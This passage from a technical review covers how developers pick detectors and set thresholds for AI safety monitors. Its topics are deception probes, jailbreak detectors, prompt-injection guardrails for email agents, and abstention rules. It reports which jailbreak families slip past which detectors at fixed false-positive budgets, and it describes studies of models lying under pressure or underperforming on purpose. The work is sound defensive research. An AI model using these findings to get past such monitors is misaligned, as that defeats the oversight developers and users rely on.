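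| Xiong and colleagues | Over 80,000 models | 13 | Varied by scenario | 6.4 points on average, up to 10.6 |

The gaps in the table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show that validators have become worse. Xiong and colleagues also tried combining the predictions of several selected models and labelling a few target images. Both methods narrowed the gap without closing it.

### The same methods on sketches and wildlife photographs

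Kay and colleagues compared five of the methods described earlier on the same candidates, along with the starting estimate of their own method, CODA, which relies on agreement among the candidates. They reported each method's regret before an expert had labelled anything. Regret is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the chosen one, in percentage points. A regret of zero means the method chose the best candidate, even if that candidate was inaccurate.

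| Regret before any target labels | Photographs to sketches | Mean of 12 DomainNet tasks | Worst of the 12 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| DEV | 4.6 | 17.5 | 49.3 | Not tested |
| Entropy | 3.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 | Not tested |
| Nuclear norm | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.5 | Not tested |
| EnsV (agreement with the average prediction) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| CODA's starting estimate | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

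When the models learned from photographs and had to recognise sketches, source validation lost only half a point, and none of the more elaborate methods did noticeably better. On iWildCam, where models identify animals in the wild, source validation lost 9.8 points and EnsV lost 0.9. The order reversed on Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue samples. Source validation lost 4.3 points and EnsV lost 13.1, so agreement is not consistently the safer choice.

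iWildCam is also a hard case partly by design. It belongs to a collection from which Kay and colleagues mainly kept tasks where source validation did badly. They left out two tasks on which it lost only 0.1 points.

DEV did worst by far, and on one task it chose a model 49 points less accurate than the best. Its unstable correction term may be the reason. However, DEVN, a variant that limits this term, was the best validator in one of the Alzheimer's scenarios that Xiong and colleagues tested, scoring 85.7% against the oracle's 93.2%. Kay and colleagues describe choosing the lowest nuclear norm, whereas the usual rule is to choose the highest. This is probably a slip in the description, because the nuclear norm results match those for entropy on seven of the 12 tasks, and choosing low values would have favoured unconfident models.

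### What a few labels change

On iWildCam, even a few target labels worked better than source validation. The average regret was 2.1 points with 50 randomly chosen labels and 1.4 with 100. CODA, which chooses the images to label, reached 0.9 points with 50. On the sketches, source validation did better without any target labels than 50 random labels did, which gave a regret of 1.3 points. A small sample is noisy and can easily favour the wrong candidate when several are nearly equal.

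More labels can even make the choice worse. On CoLA, a language task in which one class is much more common than the other, CODA's regret was 0.4 points after 50 labels and 56 points after 100. It had switched to a model that gave every input the same answer, because it overestimated how balanced the classes were. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, its regret after 100 labels was 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for random labelling. Kay and colleagues describe these failures as exceptional, and CODA did well on iWildCam, where the classes are also unbalanced. But the classes would be far more unbalanced for a detector of harmful messages than in any of these tasks.

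### Choosing a deception probe

Research on deception probes shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on choices that are hard to make without target labels. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. Using simple factual statements paired with both instructions, they trained each probe to tell from the model's activations whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive.

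The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the factual statements, the layer, and the part of the answer that the probe read. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance (AUROC), the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5%, and the part of the answer 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. They tried only three layers on Gemma, so the layer's small share doesn't mean that a developer can pick any layer.

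Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers:

| How the researchers chose the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard wording | 0.689 |
| One wording for all ten datasets, chosen on 150 labelled answers | 0.721 |
| Best wording for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 |

Probes trained on labelled answers from the target dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So even a perfect choice of wording would close only about a third of the gap between the standard probe and one trained on the target. The single wording closed about a tenth, and it had some help from the target conditions because the 150 labelled answers came from three of the test datasets.

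The standard wording did worst on a dataset where the model is under pressure to lie. Its AUROC was 0.374, which means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A wording about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. A developer who expects this kind of lie might think of that wording in advance. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether matching the wording to the type of deception helps, using synthetic examples of 16 types. The probe with the matching wording beat the standard one for 12 types, but it was among the three best for only eight. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. That seems sensible, but the results also show that knowing the type of deception isn't enough to find the best probe.

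Yoo and Skapars's method, which uses a language model to judge which parts of the activations should transfer, had mixed results. On one insider-trading task, it closed 76% of the gap between the ordinary probe and a probe trained on target labels, which reached 0.936. On deliberate underperformance, it closed only 21%. Yoo and Skapars report 78% and 25% because they compare it with their label-guided search for the best components, which reached 0.929 and 0.832. The other insider-trading task was too easy to be informative, since the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and most of the alternatives performed about equally well.

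The judge's choices contained useful information. On the two harder tasks, a probe on the 19 chosen components clearly beat one on the 19 components with the most variation, and on all three tasks it beat a probe on the 81 components the judge rejected. But the experiment used one small model and one source dataset, and the method helped least on the task that differed most from the source data.

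### Why these figures don't transfer directly to rare harms

Most of these studies measured accuracy, which is nearly useless when harm is rare. In the invented service with 100 harmful messages in a million, a monitor that never flags anything is only 0.01 percentage points less accurate than a perfect one. A validator that picked it over the perfect one would therefore have a regret of 0.01 points, better than almost any result in the table from Kay and colleagues. Their toxicity task shows the same problem with real data. The most accurate candidate was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one, so choosing by accuracy would favour a weak detector even with every label available.

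Balanced accuracy would expose the silent monitor, but it is a poor guide for a developer who can tolerate few false positives. In another invented comparison, monitor A has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, while monitor B has a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 1%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 90%, but A raises 99,990 false flags in a million messages and B raises 9,999. The AUROC figures for deception probes have a similar limitation, because they also cover thresholds that would flag far too much traffic.

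The ranking of validators is unlikely to hold for monitors either. ClassAMI and V-measure did well on images, where objects of the same kind often form visible groups. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, sorting the traffic into two groups will probably separate two kinds of ordinary message, such as code and everyday conversation. A monitor that flags all code might then get the best ClassAMI score.

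The benefit of a few labels also depends on how common the harm is. Fifty random messages from the invented service would have only a 0.5% chance of including a harmful one, so labelling them could hardly help a developer choose the monitor that catches the most harm. Labelling messages on which the candidate monitors disagree would be a better use of a reviewer's time, although it would miss any attack that gets past all the monitors.

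Validators are probably unreliable for safety mechanisms too. They were unreliable with photographs, medical scans and text, and the impossibility results described earlier give a reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. None of these benchmarks included an attacker who adapts to the chosen model, which would make selection harder. A developer can at least keep the simplest unadapted detector among the candidates, and replace it only with one that catches more attacks from several left-out families at the same false positive rate. This check needs no target labels, and it guards against a failure seen in these studies, where adaptation made the model worse.

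## Setting a threshold from harmless examples

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate requires a threshold for each of them. The most common way to set one uses only harmless examples:

1. Freeze the detector, including its instructions, its reference data and any averaging over several runs.
2. Collect m harmless examples that played no part in training or choosing the detector, and score them.
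3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the false-positive budget by m to get the number of examples that the threshold may flag. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, this is 10.
5. Set the threshold at the next score down, here the 11th highest, and flag only cases that score strictly above it.

This threshold is the 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, of the harmless scores. Its average FPR on new cases from the same source is slightly over budget, at 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. This is because a new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and 11 of those places are above the original 11th-highest score.

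Conformal calibration uses the 10th highest score instead, which gives 10/1,001, just under 1%. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to a filter for malicious email. For each email x they compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above f(x)) / (m + 1)

and act when p(x) is no higher than the budget. With fewer than 99 examples, p can never get down to 1%, so a filter with a 1% budget would flag nothing. The same p can also trigger different actions at different levels. Bista and colleagues clear an email when p is above 0.10 and block it automatically when p is 0.005 or lower, with two levels of human review in between.

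### How many examples a budget needs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one set may contain unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. With 1,000 examples and continuous scores, the true FPR exceeds the 1% budget about 46% of the time, though usually not by much. A developer who wants assurance about a particular threshold needs a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

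The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses it to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true FPR ≤ budget + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. A threshold that flags 1% of the examples might have a true FPR of up to 5.3%, so the guarantee is nearly useless if the limit is 1%. With 100,000 examples, the margin is 0.43 points.

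The DKW margin is this wide because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those that flag half the traffic, where chance moves the count most. A developer who has fixed the budget in advance needs a bound for only one threshold, and can use the binomial distribution. If f calibration examples score above the threshold, the chance that its true FPR exceeds the budget α is at most

Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to f.

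The developer picks the largest f that keeps this sum at or below δ. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, the sum is 2.9% for f = 4 and 6.6% for f = 5, so the threshold may flag four examples instead of ten. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) also replaces the plain quantile with a higher-ranked score so that the FPR stays within the budget with a chosen probability.

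| Harmless examples | Upper limit on FPR if 1% are flagged, DKW | Same, exact binomial | Flags allowed for a guaranteed 1% FPR, DKW | Same, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 1.7% | Impossible | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 1.2% | Impossible | 83 |
| 100,000 | 1.43% | 1.05% | 570 | About 950 |

All the limits in the table hold with 95% confidence. An exact guarantee at this confidence needs at least 299 calibration examples for a 1% budget and 2,995 for the 0.1% budget that Cunningham and colleagues used. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set.

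The precision of a measured FPR depends on the number of flagged examples rather than the size of the set. Its relative uncertainty is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or about 32% for 10 flags and 10% for 100. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), each threshold is based on about 24 flagged prompts, so its FPR is uncertain by about a fifth. Bista and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the size of the calibration set for one of their filters. The average FPR was 0.6% with both 100 and 1,000 examples, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails, with full human review while a new filter collects them.

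### Scores that take only a few values

Language models that give a probability as text tend to repeat the same few numbers. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o how likely each email was to be phishing. Claude gave 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10, while BERT, a smaller model trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores.

A threshold set on validation emails to allow a 1% false positive rate (FPR) gave Claude an FPR of 4.0% on the test emails. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance cannot explain the gap. More likely, many emails scored exactly at the threshold and the rule flagged all of them. Conformal calibration counts such ties as false positives when setting the threshold. It lowered the FPR to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

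GPT-4o did much worse. Its FPR fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but its detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because no available threshold gave an FPR between those two values. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this detector for a 1% budget. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave GPT-4o 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

Scores can also bunch at one end of the scale. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model whose 1% threshold was within 0.00000001 of the maximum score. Numerical noise decided some of the verdicts, and 17% to 25% of them changed from one run to the next. With budgets of 5% and 10%, the guard flagged 4.0% and 7.2% of the calibration prompts.

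The remedy is to run the calibration examples through the exact rule that will be deployed and count how many it flags. Xiao (2026) did this in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* for 21 published versions of the DonkeyRail guardrail. In every version, the reported false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR) or both were wrong, because the code had interpolated between thresholds instead of applying the stated one. For one version, the reported FPR was 50%, but the direct count gave 1.5%.

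### Thresholds from curated prompts

All these bounds assume that the calibration examples and the later harmless traffic come from the same source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the sources differ. It tested five detectors on four chat models, with twelve families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals: MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, which Zhang and colleagues had compared, and a linear probe. The fifth is a baseline that uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

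Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of 200 written instructions from Dolly, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but was between 11.6% and 27.2% on real users' requests from ToxicChat.

| FPR on ToxicChat with a 5% budget set on Dolly | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
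| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, an FPR of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most of the results are higher. MTK also had a lower FPR when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the number of prompts was not the problem.

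MTK and the linear probe exceeded the budget partly because they had already learned from Dolly, which supplied 300 of the 800 harmless prompts in their reference data. New Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. This cannot explain the results for GradSafe and the perplexity baseline, which did not use Dolly but also exceeded the budget on all four models.

Another possible explanation is that real users' logs contain attacks, so some of the "false" flags are correct. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this on WildChat, where the Dolly thresholds exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 cases. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

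The wrong calibration set can also make a threshold too strict. On Mistral, HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat and caught 3.7% of the attacks. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat raised the share of attacks caught to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

### Why a high AUROC can go with almost no detection

When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat instead, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the detector's earlier success had come from a threshold that was too low for real users.

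The average also hid large differences between attack families:

| MTK, thresholds from real users' prompts, 5% budget | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks on Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation attacks on Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Template attacks on Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Suffix attacks on Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Suffix attacks on Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the TPR against the FPR, for every FPR from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 5% make up a twentieth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.05 to the area. A detector that catches nothing below an FPR of 5% and everything above it has an AUROC of 0.95, but it is useless to a developer who must keep the FPR below 5%. If the limit is 1%, a useless detector can have an AUROC of 0.99.

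MTK on Llama 2 came close to this extreme case. As its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% (11 more false flags among 500 prompts), its detection of suffix attacks rose from 11.4% to 100%. Nearly all of these attacks scored just below the higher threshold. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% FPR.

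A slightly larger budget would solve the problem for this family on Llama 2, but Tehabsim and colleagues describe the miss on Llama 3 as stable, meaning that small changes in the threshold do not fix it. A developer who knows only that the AUROC is above 0.9 cannot tell which of these cases applies.

With a 1% budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama 3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average over the twelve families. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught 17.4%. On Llama 2, the perplexity baseline caught 17.1% of attacks with an FPR of 0.6%, although its AUROC of 0.574 was not much better than guessing. MTK had an AUROC of 0.935 on the same model but caught 12.5% with an FPR of 1.4%. Choosing between the two by AUROC would have meant catching fewer attacks and raising more false flags. The baseline caught every suffix attack but did poorly on fluently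 written attacks, so it is more useful as an addition to the other detectors than as a replacement.

Other studies show the same mismatch between AUROC and detection rate. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the best unsupervised detector on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 45.7% of unsafe cases at a 5% FPR. On Ministral, the unsupervised detector that caught the most had a lower AUROC than four others. As described earlier, ODIN does well on Tiny ImageNet with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that with such a threshold it misses 50.9% of photographs of house numbers, despite an AUROC of 0.899. Benchmarks often hide such differences by choosing a new threshold for each set of outliers, whereas a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all of them.

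### Changing the reference data

A detector depends on the examples used to fit it as well as those used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts in MTK's reference set with prompts that were in the style of the suffix attacks but did not come from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to a 5% budget.

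| Suffix attacks caught / average for the other eleven families | Original references | Ordinary replacements | Suffix-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On three models, the new references closed most or all of the gap, with modestly worse results elsewhere. On Mistral, they made detection worse for the suffix attacks and far worse for everything else. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to test the old attacks again.

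Even random choices can change a detector's results. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference prompts from the same sources and kept everything else fixed, detection of suffix attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They warn that differences between draws were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. They also ran the released detector with about 50 random seeds, which affect the references, the test sample and part of the model. The published seed had the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the other. Results from one seed may therefore overstate a detector's performance, whatever the reason for choosing that seed.

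These experiments used published attacks that nobody had tailored to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The tests of HiddenDetect and most of those of GradSafe also used the researchers' own adapted versions, so the results don't amount to a ranking.

### Moving a threshold between harmless sources

Curated instructions differ from real requests in obvious ways, but two logs of real requests can also differ from each other. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, then applied them to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large log of chatbot conversations. The same filters had removed toxic, very long and duplicate prompts from both. Each monitor flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. By the exact bound, 10,000 examples should have kept the FPR below about 1.2%, so sampling error is not the cause. The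 logs did differ in language, with 46% of the WildChat prompts in English against 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where personal details had been removed.

The thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and the guards caught fewer harmful requests with them than with thresholds set on WildChat. Karne measured the difference on 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. WildGuard missed 177 of them with its WildChat threshold and 258 with its LMSYS threshold. Qwen3Guard missed 245 and 330, respectively. Two developers who both report a 1% FPR for the same guard may therefore be describing quite different levels of protection.

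Xiao tested agents that answer email. DonkeyRail flags a reply that closely resembles the records the agent has retrieved, because the agent may be passing on an instruction that an attacker hid in them. Xiao collected 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, and set each threshold just above the fourth-highest score. This allowed up to three false flags for each model, but there were none, so each model's top four scores must have been tied.

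Xiao then collected 192 more harmless replies from each model, using new request templates and new record formats. The threshold flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). Most false flags at DonkeyRail's default threshold had come from replies that quoted a record or reused a template, as the user had explicitly asked. The strict threshold also caught only one of Luna's 19 replies that passed on an instruction, compared with 11 at the default.

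If the replies had been independent, the exact bound for this rule would have been about 4%. But each set of 192 came from only 24 templates, so it held less information than 192 unrelated replies. Chance may explain some of the 7.8%, but hardly the 35.9%. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false flags. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

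A change of source does not always push the false positive rate (FPR) over budget. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one archive and tested on another, with an FPR budget of 1%. Claude's FPR was 0.6% in one direction and 0.8% in the other. GPT-4o's was 0.0% and 1.7%, and BERT's was 2.1% in one direction.

Thresholds can fail completely when the calibration set contains few harmless cases. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector for long conversations whose original threshold came from a dataset in which many of the supposedly harmless cases were direct attacks. With that threshold, the detector flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a test. Calibrating only on hard harmless prompts can also fail. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a probe with a threshold set only on alarming-sounding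 harmless prompts flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Why more examples do not fix the wrong source

The real FPR can differ from the budget for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of calibration examples and shrinks as the developer collects more. The second is the difference between the calibration source and the target conditions, which more examples from the same source won't reduce.

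In an invented example, 90% of the harmless prompts in a public log are everyday questions and 10% are about computer security. A monitor's threshold flags 0.2% of the everyday questions and 8.2% of the security questions, so its false positive rate (FPR) on the log is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%. The product that uses the monitor turns out to be popular with programmers, and half of its harmless prompts are about security. The monitor's FPR in the product is therefore 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 8.2% = 4.2%.

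With 1,000 examples from the log, the developer gets a rough estimate of this threshold and an FPR of around 4.2%. With ten million, both the threshold and the 4.2% FPR are almost exact. The DKW margin is then only 0.04 percentage points, but it covers only sampling error in the log, not the difference between the log and the product. Five hundred harmless prompts from the product itself would be more useful. If a threshold flags just one of them, the exact bound gives 95% confidence that its FPR is at most 1%.

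Bista and colleagues note that when the source changes, the conformal guarantee weakens from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference in frequency, over all sets of inputs, between the calibration source and the harmless target traffic. In the invented example, the share of security questions rises by 40 percentage points, so the bound is 41%, which is correct but of no practical use. A developer who has no target data also cannot calculate ε.

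If the false positive rate ranges from 0.5% to 4% across the harmless stand-in sets described earlier, that range is a better pre-launch guide to the likely rate after launch than the narrow confidence interval from any one set.

### What a threshold report should state

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the source of the calibration data, the FPR on traffic similar to the product's, and the TPR for each attack family at a stated budget. They also recommend reporting results from several draws of the reference data and using AUROC only as a supplement. Xiao adds that the report should describe the mix of harmless tasks used to measure any FPR. The invented report below combines these recommendations with the checks described above.

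| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Model, instructions and reference data, all frozen on 3 March |
| Calibration set | 10,000 first messages from a public chat log, 60% in English, after reviewers removed 35 harmful ones |
| Rule | Flag scores strictly above 0.931; no other example shares that score |
| Direct count | 83 of 10,000 flagged |
| Sampling guarantee | FPR at most 1% with 95% confidence, for traffic from the same source only |
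| FPR on other harmless sets | 2.6% on a second chat log, 0.4% on curated instructions, 7% on alarming-sounding prompts |
| TPR by attack family | 91%, 78%, 64% and 9% |
| TPR with a slightly different threshold | The 9% becomes 12% if the FPR doubles, so the miss is stable |
| Different reference data | Over ten draws, the TPR for the weakest family ranges from 2% to 31% |
| When the threshold expires | After any change to the model, its instructions or its reference data |

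Only the "sampling guarantee" row comes with a proof, and the row below it shows two harmless sets on which the threshold exceeds its budget. The developer of this monitor must also decide how to handle the family with a TPR of 9%. Lowering the threshold would barely help, since doubling the false flags gains only three percentage points. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a detector when its budget implies an unacceptable detection rate, which here means finding another detector or adding one that catches this family.

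## Setting abstention rules with labels from another domain

A developer can limit false flags using only harmless examples, but setting an abstention rule requires questions with known answers, because the rule has to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Before launch, those questions usually come from another domain.

In selective prediction, a model produces an answer and a confidence for each question. The system shows the answer if the confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise.

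### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 familiar questions, and users later ask 1,000 questions from a new domain:

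| Invented example: threshold | Familiar: answered | Familiar: wrong | New domain: answered | New domain: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 300 | 54 (18%) |
| 0.7 | 700 | 35 (5%) | 600 | 150 (25%) |
| 0.5 | 900 | 108 (12%) | 850 | 289 (34%) |
| None | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

With a threshold of 0.7, the error rate among answered questions rises from 5% to 25% in the new domain. Confidence falls too, but less than accuracy does. Coverage drops by 10 percentage points, while accuracy on all questions drops by 23. A developer who watched only coverage after launch would see the system abstain slightly more often and might think it was working well. Raising the threshold to 0.9 still leaves 18% of the answers wrong.

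### From labelled answers to a threshold

Split conformal calibration produces a set of plausible answers to each question:

1. Freeze the model and set aside n questions with known answers that played no part in training it.
2. Give each question a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 questions and α = 10%, this is the 900th.
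4. For a new question, keep every answer whose own score is no higher than that.

On average, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, for the same reason given for the conformal threshold in the previous section. The system can then answer when the set holds one option and abstain otherwise. But the 90% applies to all questions together, and most of the sets that miss the right answer may be ones with a single option.

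Conformal risk control works with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(number of wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

At 0.7, the share of all the familiar questions that get a wrong answer is 36/1,001, or 3.6%. An earlier method limits this same share, according to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026). People who rely on the answers will care more about the share of given answers that are wrong, which is 5% here.

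Learn then Test can limit that share directly:

1. List some candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive.
2. For the strictest, compute an upper confidence bound on the error among answered questions, for example with the exact binomial method.
3. If the bound is below the target, move on to the next threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

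For the familiar questions, the 90% upper bounds on the error rate at thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are about 3.2%, 6.2% and 13.5%. A developer with a 10% target would therefore choose 0.7. With a 5% target, only 0.9 passes, although the observed error at 0.7 is exactly 5%.

All three methods assume that the calibration questions and the later ones are exchangeable. The threshold of 0.7 passed a valid test for a 10% target, yet a quarter of the answers given at that threshold in the new domain were wrong. As with the false-positive thresholds in the previous section, the guarantee weakens as the two sources differ more. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the share of all questions that get a wrong answer exceeds the target, on average, by no more than the largest gap in that share between the domains at any single threshold. In the invented example, that gap is 23 points.

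Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small language models and varied only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, they ran the models at a low temperature with 4-bit quantization and aimed for answer sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. Sets calibrated with the same settings contained it 90.2% of the time. Sets calibrated with the eleven other combinations of settings contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and the worst combination for each model averaged 50.8%.

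The effect was much smaller on some other datasets, and no simple ordering of the settings predicted it. Calibrating once for each combination of settings and keeping the most cautious threshold restored the 90% in nearly all cases, but it made the sets larger, so a system that answers only when the set has one option would abstain more often. A developer who expects to change the serving settings can run this check before launch, since it needs no target data.

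### Learning from one unfamiliar domain to prepare for another

The methods above choose a threshold for a given confidence score. A developer can also try to improve the score with labels from a domain that is neither the source nor the target. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with BERT, an early language model, which they trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They took five other question-answering datasets and tried all 20 ways of using one for the extra labels and another as the unseen target.

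They then trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known domain. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from the unknown domain.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
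|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, after also training the model on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The top probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. When it was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. The top probability worked about as well as the calibrator when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the unknown domain, so the problem was mainly comparing questions across domains.

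At 80% accuracy, using a calibrator added 5.4 points of coverage, and including data from the known domain added another 2.4. Kamath and colleagues also averaged the model's probabilities over 30 runs with parts of the network switched off at random. This method reached 57.5% coverage without a calibrator or data from another domain, but it took 30 times as much computing.

The calibrator's benefit depended on which datasets were paired. It was largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, both built from web snippets, in either direction. Learning from other datasets helped little with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Developers who know roughly what the new domain will look like can train the calibrator on a similar one, but they should expect a smaller gain if they have no idea.

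Kamath and colleagues report the highest coverage that any threshold could achieve at 80% accuracy on the test questions. Finding that threshold requires test labels, which a developer would not have before launch. The experiment therefore shows that the calibrator ranks answers better, but not that a threshold chosen without those labels would deliver 80% accuracy.

### Thresholds fixed in advance on newer models

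Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fixed their thresholds in advance in *SHIFT-JEV*, a study of language models that pick one option from a list, as when a company sorts customer messages by topic. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four familiar tasks. They also trained a risk score to predict the models' mistakes, using those tasks and two proxy tasks, one on science questions and one on emotions in text. Then they set the thresholds with Learn then Test for a target error of 10%.

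They tested each rule on nine shifted datasets with three training runs, for 27 tests per model. Some datasets had new subjects, some differed in how often each answer was right, and some had reworded or reordered options.

| Rule, with a 10% target | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over target | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests over target | Qwen3-4B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, answering when one option remains | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
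| Top probability, threshold from familiar and proxy data | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
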